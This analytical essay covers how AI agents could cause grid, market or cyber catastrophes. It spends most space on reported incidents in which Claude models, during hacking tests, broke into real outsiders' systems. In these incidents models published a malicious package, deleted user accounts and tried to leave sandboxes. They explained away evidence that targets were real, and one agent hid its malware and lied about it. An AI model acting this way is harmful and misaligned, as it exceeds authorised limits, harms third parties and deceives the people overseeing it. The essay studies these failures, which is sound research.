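An AI agent could cause a blackout even without the authority to switch anything. An agent that sorts alarms could rank an urgent one as routine. This could be harder to notice than the 2003 failure, when the alarms stopped, because operators would still be receiving sensible summaries. An agent that reviews maintenance requests could recommend two that are safe separately but unsafe together. An agent that drafts relay settings could leave an error that stays hidden until the next heat wave.

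### How copies could fail together

The failure of FirstEnergy's backup server is a small example of correlated failure. The backup was a separate machine, but it took over the same program in the same stalled state, so it failed after 13 minutes.

Copies of one AI model at several utilities could have a similar weakness. Suppose four organizations watch the same part of the grid, and each independently misses one dangerous overload in ten. All four would miss the same overload only once in 10,000 overloads. If they all relied on a model with the same blind spot, they could all miss one in ten. In 2003, AEP's calls were useful because its operators had a different view of the grid. If AEP and FirstEnergy had used the same faulty assistant, AEP might never have made the call that FirstEnergy dismissed.

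This would require a shared trigger that makes the copies fail at the same time, such as an unusual kind of data that confuses all of them. If they failed at different times, neighboring utilities could help with each failure as it happened.

A more mundane shared trigger would be an error in weather forecasting. The utility Santee Cooper is adopting a Google weather model, and the utility's chief financial officer told reporters that a one-degree forecasting error can change the power it needs by about 100 MW. If 15 utilities of that size used the same model and it made the same one-degree error for all of them, they could be 1,500 MW short at the same time. Grid operators keep reserves for such shortfalls, so the most likely result is expensive emergency power. But those reserves would then be unavailable if something else went wrong.

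### Why a catastrophe would be difficult to cause

Protective devices make lasting damage much less likely than a blackout. Relays disconnect generators before unstable conditions can wreck them, so the generators can help restart the grid. This is one reason the 2003 blackout lasted days rather than weeks. An outage lasting many weeks would probably kill far more people, but to cause one, an agent would generally have to defeat the protection as well as misuse the controls. Unrelated mistakes are unlikely to do both, although an agent with access to relay settings could weaken many devices by repeating one error.

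Regional separation also limits the damage. The split in 2003 spared most of the eastern grid, and a water plant's failure mainly affects the people the plant serves. But the 2003 split depended on which lines happened to be long and how their relays were set, rather than on careful planning. The task force concluded from simulations that special systems for detecting a cascade and splitting the grid would not have helped that day.

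Operators can also take over by hand. Even without alarms, most of FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting accurate data, and operators could have slowly checked the screens one by one if they had known about the fault. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Manual control is therefore a good safeguard now, but it could become less effective as agents become more common.

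Slow adoption is probably the main protection at present. Utilities are cautious, regulators are asking questions, and much of the equipment is too old to work easily with AI. But utilities may not be as cautious about office software as they are about physical equipment, and an agent on the business network could reach the control network if someone has left a connection and a password where it can find them.

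### Which links exist today

Two of the steps from error to catastrophe can happen in a power grid even without AI agents. Failures can develop faster than operators can respond, and they can spread across a region. Agents already make the kinds of errors that could start such a failure, including forgetting what is out of service and acting on outdated data.

AI agents mostly lack permission to control the grid. The known ones advise people, and official guidance would keep it that way. A tired reviewer could still approve bad advice, but other operators, grid simulations and relays would then have a chance to catch the mistake. AI agents could in principle fail in the same way across several utilities, but there is no public example of this. Failed recovery is the least likely step toward a catastrophe, because the grid can usually restart if its equipment survives.

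An agent is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe through the grid today, though this could change quickly if utilities connect agents to control systems. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* argues that regulators need to know which decisions each AI system is authorized to make. Regulators should also ask what each system has access to, since by Crane's account an agent deleted PocketOS's live database though nobody at the company had decided to let it.

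## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and AI agents in finance

Stockbrokers let ordinary software trade on its own long before AI agents existed. On August 1, 2012, a fault in such software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight was involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

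### How one missed server cost $460 million

Knight's order router took "parent" orders from customers, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The trouble began years before the loss:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
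2. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. It reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg, to activate the new code.
3. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.
4. From about 8:01 on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
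5. Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending child orders.
6. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. Power Peg was still on those too, so new orders activated it there as well.

By the time Knight stopped the router, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

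A working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. At the average pace over the 45 minutes, the position would have passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw it growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

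Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Several of the coding agents that deleted live data similarly confused what was live with what was a test. Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. By then an SEC rule required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

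### A repeatable fault and a chain reaction

Power Peg's code was deterministic rather than erratic. The eighth server mishandled the flagged orders the same way each time, so its error-incoherence was close to 0. The case is evidence about speed and failed recovery, since the attempted repair spread one server's fault to all eight.

An AI trading agent could make the same mistake if it forgot a completed purchase, as the Stockholm café's agent forgot old orders, and bought again. It would probably repeat orders much more slowly than Power Peg did. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured more than four minutes per decision for TradingAgents, an academic design that uses several language-model agents. At that pace it would make about eleven decisions in 45 minutes, so the damage would depend mostly on the size of each order. An agent could repeat the mistake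 much faster if it set up a fast trading program that contained the same error.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 began with software that did what its user had asked. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when others traded more. Buyers were already scarce that afternoon. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the US futures regulator, explained in *Crash Cart* that traders who exploit price differences between markets carried the disruption to other venues within minutes. He concluded that there was "no one culprit".

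In the flash crash, prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. Knight's failure was in some ways the opposite, because Knight's own system was plainly broken and the firm took most of the loss. The flash crash is the better model for a group of AI agents that each behave sensibly by their own standards but do damage by reacting to one another.

### What agents do in banks and brokerages

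Most of the AI agents that financial firms describe publicly prepare work for a person to approve. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, surveyed the use of these agents in June 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) found little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading, though some are exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

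Banks have gone further in lending and fraud detection. The Singaporean bank DBS is building agents into the preparation of credit memos, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that run by themselves for hours, but considered longer-running ones unready because of security concerns. An unnamed bank in the FSB's report uses generative AI to draft loan proposals in 15 minutes instead of more than a day. The tool extracts financial data with just over 80% accuracy, so credit staff may have to catch errors in almost one in five items.

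In payments, the FSB describes an agent at a large bank that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them. It has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and staff review each one before it takes effect. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, which suggests that banks can also lose money by keeping agents out.

Private investors may be less cautious. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood, a US brokerage app, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. This is consistent with the FSB's finding, which covers financial institutions rather than their customers. The number of accounts doesn't show how much money the agents control or how often they trade without asking.

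Financial authorities worry most about many firms relying on the same few models. The FSB warns that common models, data or infrastructure could make firms act alike and amplify herding, in which traders copy one another instead of judging for themselves. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

The FSB's final guidance came out in October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped an earlier suggestion to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people. Approval triggers would help with a single large mistaken order, but much less with thousands of small orders that all go the same way, since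 each one could look too minor to need approval.

These warnings are based more on reasoning than on measurement. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found that no study it reviewed had applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose 10,000 agents each place one mistaken order for $10,000 of the same stock. If each is equally likely to buy or sell, independently of the others, most of the orders offset one another and the typical imbalance is $1 million (√10,000 × $10,000). If they all make the same mistake, so that all buy or all sell, the imbalance is $100 million.

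Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula. If N agents' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same, so even a tiny correlation matters in a large population. With a ρ of 0.01, the typical imbalance in the example rises from $1 million to about $10 million.

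To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value, and compared what was left. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference.

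That figure probably overstates how closely single decisions by separate agents would match, because the team averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models. Averaging removed much of the run-to-run variation that makes an agent erratic. The averaged answers could also reflect sensible reactions to price trends or analysts' views, not just errors. But even a correlation far below 0.5 would matter in a market with thousands of agents.

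Their simulated market shows that acting alike can also be useful. Language models traded alongside participants who placed random orders, while the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The team then gave every agent eight comments in every round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time. This was a harsh test, because the comments all told the agents to trade on the lower figure, while real news is usually more mixed.

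*Machine Spirits* (2026) splits the error in agents' price predictions into a part the agents share and a part that differs from agent to agent. The "Hot Mess" experiment used nearly the same split, but between runs instead of agents. In simulated markets where every trader ran on the same model, some models produced price bubbles and others didn't. Errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times larger for the models that produced bubbles, and their agents had settled on the same wrong strategy. For the other models, differences between agents made up most of the error.

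The evidence from real markets is more limited. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a finding that orders for shares in hard-to-analyze companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's public launch. Shared reliance on AI could explain that, though much else changed in markets around the same time.

Cancellation also protects only the price. If one agent wrongly pays a supplier $1 million and another wrongly withholds $1 million from a different supplier, the errors sum to zero, but both companies still have a problem.

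### Four hundred agents in one stock

Wang and Saxena ran the most detailed test of how agents' reactions could cause a crash. They put three models, none at the frontier by December 2026, in 36 market situations and recorded nine answers per model in each. They then simulated hundreds of agents that made each choice as often as the models had. Each agent held 300 shares priced at $100 and decided every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below the stock's true value.

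The market faced three shocks: a fake negative headline, an ordinary sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a larger sale meant to resemble the 2010 flash crash. The table gives the average deepest fall in price.

| Agents in the market | Fake headline | Ordinary sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
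| 400 using DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Both sales happened without an attacker. DeepSeek's agents sold because the price was falling, and their selling pushed it down further. Letting them decide every minute instead of every four minutes deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9%.

DeepSeek and Gemini chose to sell in every response to the headline, whereas Luna chose to sell in only 77%. Luna's agents still crashed the market nearly as often as the others. Erratic agents' trades can cancel out if some buy while others sell, but Luna's agents varied between selling and holding, so on average they still sold heavily.

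Other kinds of variety helped more. In the headline runs, 400 agents crashed the market every time when they shared a cycle, but only 13% of the time when their cycles had different lengths. With 600 agents on different cycles, the market still crashed in 97% of the runs. An even mix of the three models reduced the 2010-sized fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, mainly because Luna's agents ignored falling prices.

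The simulated stock was thinly traded, and the sums were small. Four hundred agents held $12 million of shares between them, and their owners lost about $620,000, or 5.2%, after the headline. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to crash the price every time. That number is about 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported, but the agents would all have to hold the same stock and rely on the same model to cause such a crash.

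### From a firm's loss to a financial crisis

A trading error can grow through three stages, and different safeguards apply at each.

| Stage | What has to go wrong | Closest precedent | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's loss | An agent sends bad orders and nothing outside it caps them | Knight Capital, 2012 | Pre-trade limits and a kill switch |
| Market disruption | Other traders, or copies of the agent, sell into the same fall | Flash crash, 2010 | Trading halts, willing buyers, canceled trades |
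| Solvency or payments crisis | Several large firms can't pay what they owe, or many banks can't process payments | None caused by an AI agent | Capital reserves, emergency lending, backup payment systems |

Pre-trade limits are the best protection at the first stage, because they block an oversized order whether it comes from a forgetful agent or old code. US and European rules already require them for automated trading. Wang and Saxena examined the released code for seven academic trading agents and found that none had a position limit or stop-loss outside the language model. But none of that code could place real orders, and a broker handling real orders would have to apply its own limits. Knight is a better reason to doubt that requiring limits is enough, since it was subject to the US rule and believed it complied.

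Limits on each customer can't stop many customers from selling at once. Four hundred investors who each sell $30,000 of shares could all be well within their limits. Trading halts are meant for this situation, and Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, called for "deep breath mechanisms" after the flash crash. US exchanges now pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5% either side of its average over the last five minutes. This pause never started in 300 headline runs of the simulation, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. The pause did start during the 2010-sized crash, and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

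Wang and Saxena got better results with a rule that blocked agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without querying the model. With 400 agents, the headline then lowered the price by only 1.1%, and the two sales did no more damage than they would have without agents. In calm markets, the rule produced about 0.6 false alarms an hour for DeepSeek's agents and 2.4 for Gemini's. A broker might well switch off a safeguard that stopped trading that often, or loosen its threshold.

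Some safeguards can themselves cause a crash when every agent uses them. A stop-loss automatically sells a holding once it has lost a set amount. When every agent had one set at 3%, 400 of 450 shocks grew into price drops of more than half, because each wave of sales triggered the next. When agents instead had to stop trading at the same loss, without selling, they did not deepen the 2010-sized crash at all.

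Canceling trades is a weaker remedy. After the flash crash, US exchanges canceled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before it. In 2012, they canceled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to honor the rest of its trades. Exchanges can undo trades at absurd prices, but a firm whose agent buys billions of dollars of shares at slightly bad prices will usually have to keep them.

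Neither precedent reached the third stage. Knight nearly failed, but its losses didn't bankrupt its trading partners, and the flash crash ended before falling prices could force many borrowers to sell. For agents to cause a solvency crisis, prices would have to stay low until lenders demanded more collateral and firms sold still more to provide it. The simulation is a weak test of this, because its other traders always buy when the price is below the true value, which pushes it back up. Halving their buying deepened the 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents to 31.6%.

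Real markets may have no such buyers if prices were too high to begin with. Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction. In those conditions, agents that sell at the same time could set off a fall that doesn't reverse, although the overpricing and the debt behind it would be the main causes of the resulting crisis. Such a crisis could ruin many people without meeting the legal threshold for a catastrophe, because trading losses are not property damage.

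A payments crisis could happen without falling prices. The nearest guide to its scale is the global IT outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI agents. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the outage's cost at about $5.4 billion and describes it as an example of many companies depending on a few technology suppliers. An agent could cause something similar if many banks used it to block suspicious payments and it began rejecting legitimate ones at all of them. The fraud agent in the FSB's example can't do this alone because it only proposes rules for staff to review, but approval fatigue could weaken that review.

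## Claude's break-ins during security tests in 2026

There is no public record of an AI agent causing a blackout or a market crash, so most of the evidence on those pathways comes from ordinary software and simulations. But AI agents have broken into real organizations' computers. The best-documented cases are four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked outsiders during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is unusually useful because Anthropic resampled the recorded runs and changed what the models saw, which nobody has publicly done for the PocketOS deletion.

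All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. None of the prompts listed which computers Claude could attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking. Under these conditions, one mistaken belief about a target was enough to lead a model to attack an outsider's computer.

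Anthropic began looking for break-ins by Claude in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later found a seventh, and a wider search of 481 million records turned up nothing else as serious. Six in 141,000 is about one in 23,500, so a test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss the problem. The rate among runs that actually had internet access may be much higher.

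### The four incidents

Anthropic dates one incident to January 2026 and the earliest of the others to April.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognized that the exercise was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because of another configuration mistake. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it found a route to the internet, took administrator control of a stranger's computer, collected more passwords and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it used up its token budget.

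Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company in four separate runs of one exercise, because the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real business. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the practice target without finding the flag. It then came across the real company's web application and attacked that instead. It downloaded user records, read chat histories and deleted a user's account, and it stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

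Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions. It soon tried to get the flag by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Publishing it took more than a thousand further actions, because the model needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when its session ended.

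The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model went looking for it and reached the internet. It used roughly 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether what it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. It mistook neighboring computers for other contestants' targets and broke into one of them. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped its attack.

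### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the break-ins as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones, because the prompts had ruled out internet access. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest model had stopped without help.

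By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two faults in them, which the September assessment calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier claims about what Claude had believed, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

The July explanation was accurate but incomplete. Sealing off the network would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic still maintains. The prompts also stated that Claude had no internet access, when they should have told it not to use the internet. A model that gets online has evidence that the statement is false, but a ban would still apply. These mistakes explain how the models could reach strangers, but not why Mythos 5 uploaded its package to the real PyPI after writing that doing so would be "NOT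 okay".

Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models. In September it announced an agreement that gives METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to Anthropic's records and staff to investigate the four incidents. METR does not appear to have published the results yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026) came out in October, but it was fairly light and based only on an internal Anthropic report.

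The best outside check so far concerns a different incident. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that agents it had deliberately given internet access in a security test had targeted real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the owner to accept it. UK AISI then ran its own experiments on why the incident had happened.

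### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

To measure biased reasoning, Anthropic showed each tool result from Mythos 5's PyPI run, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% of them that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

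Some of Claude's reasons for thinking the environment was staged were poor. It treated the date, 2026, as evidence, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, though. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while nobody asked the model during its run. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt, which wrongly ruled out internet access. A model given that prompt can reasonably take a real system for part of a simulation. But that excuse weakens as the evidence builds up, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

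The model's stated beliefs also changed during the run, although its internet access was real throughout. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the PyPI plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share was about 15% by action 250 and fell to almost zero after the system condensed the model's history. It was still near zero when the model published the package. After the system condensed the history again, the share rose to about 40%.

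When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases, and in 56% it switched to claiming that everything was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

To test whether better evidence would change what Mythos 5 did, Anthropic also restarted the model just before it committed to the PyPI plan and added technical details that made the internet look more real. The share of runs in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one run, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless" of whether it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation.

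An unambiguous statement worked better. When Anthropic added a line to the latest tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of these runs it searched for a simulated way to upload it. This suggests that the model would not attack a target it had just been told was real, but would treat almost any remaining doubt as a reason to continue.

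In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI found the model harder to stop. They took the run in which Mythos 5 had targeted the software project and edited the condensed history the model was working from, adding up to 16 facts showing that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Once they had added about four facts, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would cause harm. But with all 16 facts added, it carried on attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

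The two findings may be consistent. Anthropic put its warning in the latest result, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a long summary of earlier work. Mythos 5 may give more weight to what it has read most recently.

### A reminder that stopped working within three turns

Anthropic tested this more directly by giving Mythos 5 a message that limited it to the computers named in its task. Anthropic varied how many turns of the model's own work came between that message and the next action.

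| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the research model. It resembles the plant agent's fading rule about the valve, but happens much faster. The reminder lost more than half of its effect in three turns while it was still in the context window, so a larger window would not solve the problem. Three turns are too few to show whether the reminder's effect would keep shrinking or level off at around 40%.

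The experiment may exaggerate how quickly a reminder loses its effect in practice. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original run, which had no reminder, so the model was reading a history in which it had already ignored the instruction. A model that received the reminder during a live run would probably stop immediately and never build up such a history. But when an agent does ignore an instruction once, seeing this in its history may make it more likely to do so again. Lee's study of tool use similarly found that one unusual tool call made another more likely.

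### How likely the research model was to stop

Anthropic later restarted the research model many times from the point where it had recognized the real company, letting each run continue for up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of these runs. In July, its decision to stop in the original run had looked like a sign that newer models behave better.

Evidence that the situation was real did affect whether the model stopped. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. But the evidence the model had actually seen, a real company's name, was usually not enough to make it stop.

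How much a 5.5% chance matters depends on whether the model gets a fresh chance to stop later. If each stretch of ten actions were independent of the others, the chance of stopping at some point in a hundred actions would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 0.43.

The chance would pass 50% after about 120 actions and reach 94% after 500. An agent like this would probably stop eventually, but it could do a lot of damage first.

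The stretches may not be independent. Suppose in 5.5% of runs the model interprets the company's name correctly and stops, and in the rest it explains the name away and never reconsiders. The chance of stopping would then still be 5.5% after a thousand actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether this or independence is closer to the truth. The momentum effect suggests the choices are correlated, because each further attack gives the model another reason to treat attacking as normal. Using 5.5% for every stretch is also optimistic, because Anthropic measured it just after the model had seen unusually clear evidence.

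Most other models did worse when started from the same point. Mythos 5 stopped in under 1% of runs, and six others, including Opus 5, never stopped. Only the newer Mythos 5.1 did better. It stopped in about 14% of runs, which would give it a 78% chance of stopping within a hundred actions if the stretches were independent. However, all of these models were continuing another model's work and might have acted differently in runs they had started themselves.

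The research model was also biased in how it read evidence, though less than Mythos 5. During its long debate about whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of the evidence as suggesting that it was, while a separate copy that saw each item alone counted 66%. The model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of Anthropic's replays of the debate, but when asked afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

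The model persisted partly because it had no way to stop. After Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it quit within four turns every time its target disappeared. The early Opus 4.6 persisted partly for the same reason. It tried to quit eight times, and might also have caused no harm if its quit command had worked.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

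When Anthropic asked during the attack whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. But 75% of its answers also claimed that it had authorization. It usually said the company must have an arrangement with the organizers, because the company's website was reachable from the exercise and its name matched.

The model rarely examined this assumption. In replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

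Anthropic therefore tried two kinds of cue. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the share of runs in which the model interacted with the real site, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site stating that access was not permitted lowered the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read pages or data. A direct note in the user's turn lowered the share to zero.

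Opus 4.7's fault is much easier to correct than Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 acted on a false assumption that it could have checked with one question, and it mostly obeyed once something contradicted that assumption. It was still reckless, because it deleted an account on a system it knew was live without checking whether it was allowed to be there.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew the internet was real

If Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated, its behavior would be closer to deception than to error. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. It used one tool that turns activations into a paragraph of plain English and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

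The model's reasoning called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these the first tool's output described a real environment. The second tool found slightly more activity associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" in sentences that called the environment simulated than in similar text (11.6% of positions compared with 8.2%). The text the model wrote at those points expressed neither kind of doubt.

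This evidence is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the word "real" in them is ambiguous. For example, one description was of a "real" payment page loading, which could just mean that the page worked. Anthropic also found signs of rationalization in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 claimed that its actions were harmless. But a model writing an argument for continuing might produce those signs whether or not it believes the argument.

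A simpler experiment gives slightly better evidence. When Anthropic presented its question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers, up from 13%. Its answers therefore depended partly on who would see them, which is troubling. But Mythos 5 still denied any harm in most of its private answers, and it could have been guessing what each questioner wanted to hear.

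The evidence is consistent with a model that had some unspoken doubts, but it doesn't establish that the model knew the truth and hid it. Even if the model did hide it, Anthropic found no goal beyond finishing the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four incidents.

The UK incident was less reassuring. The Record reports that when a user of the code-sharing site GitHub identified the malware, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the evidence and claimed that it had included the malicious part by accident. This doesn't meet the definition of scheming, because the agent deceived strangers rather than its overseers, and did so in service of the assigned exercise. But an agent that will hide evidence from strangers to finish a task might also hide it from its overseers if they were in the way.

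### The simulated replications

Seven runs are too few to show how often models behave this way, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises in which models could get the flag only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant a malicious package, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. It also tested whether models would try to break out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, during ordinary software work. Järviniemi and colleagues separately created 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

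| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in a capture-the-flag exercise (Anthropic) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox during software work (Anthropic) | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attempt to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

In all three tests, Mythos 5 did far worse than the newer models. The sandbox test matters most for everyday use, because nobody had told the models to attack anything. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

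The ranking is more informative than the percentages. In Anthropic's tests, another AI model ran each scenario and tried to draw out bad behavior, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often agents face impossible tasks with unclear permissions in real use.

A more basic problem with the simulations is that models did severe harm in the capture-the-flag test only when they had correctly decided that at least some of what they faced was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. A model that attacks a company because it correctly believes the company is fake might leave a real one alone. The results are still worth taking seriously because Mythos 5 used the same excuse in the real incidents, where it was false.

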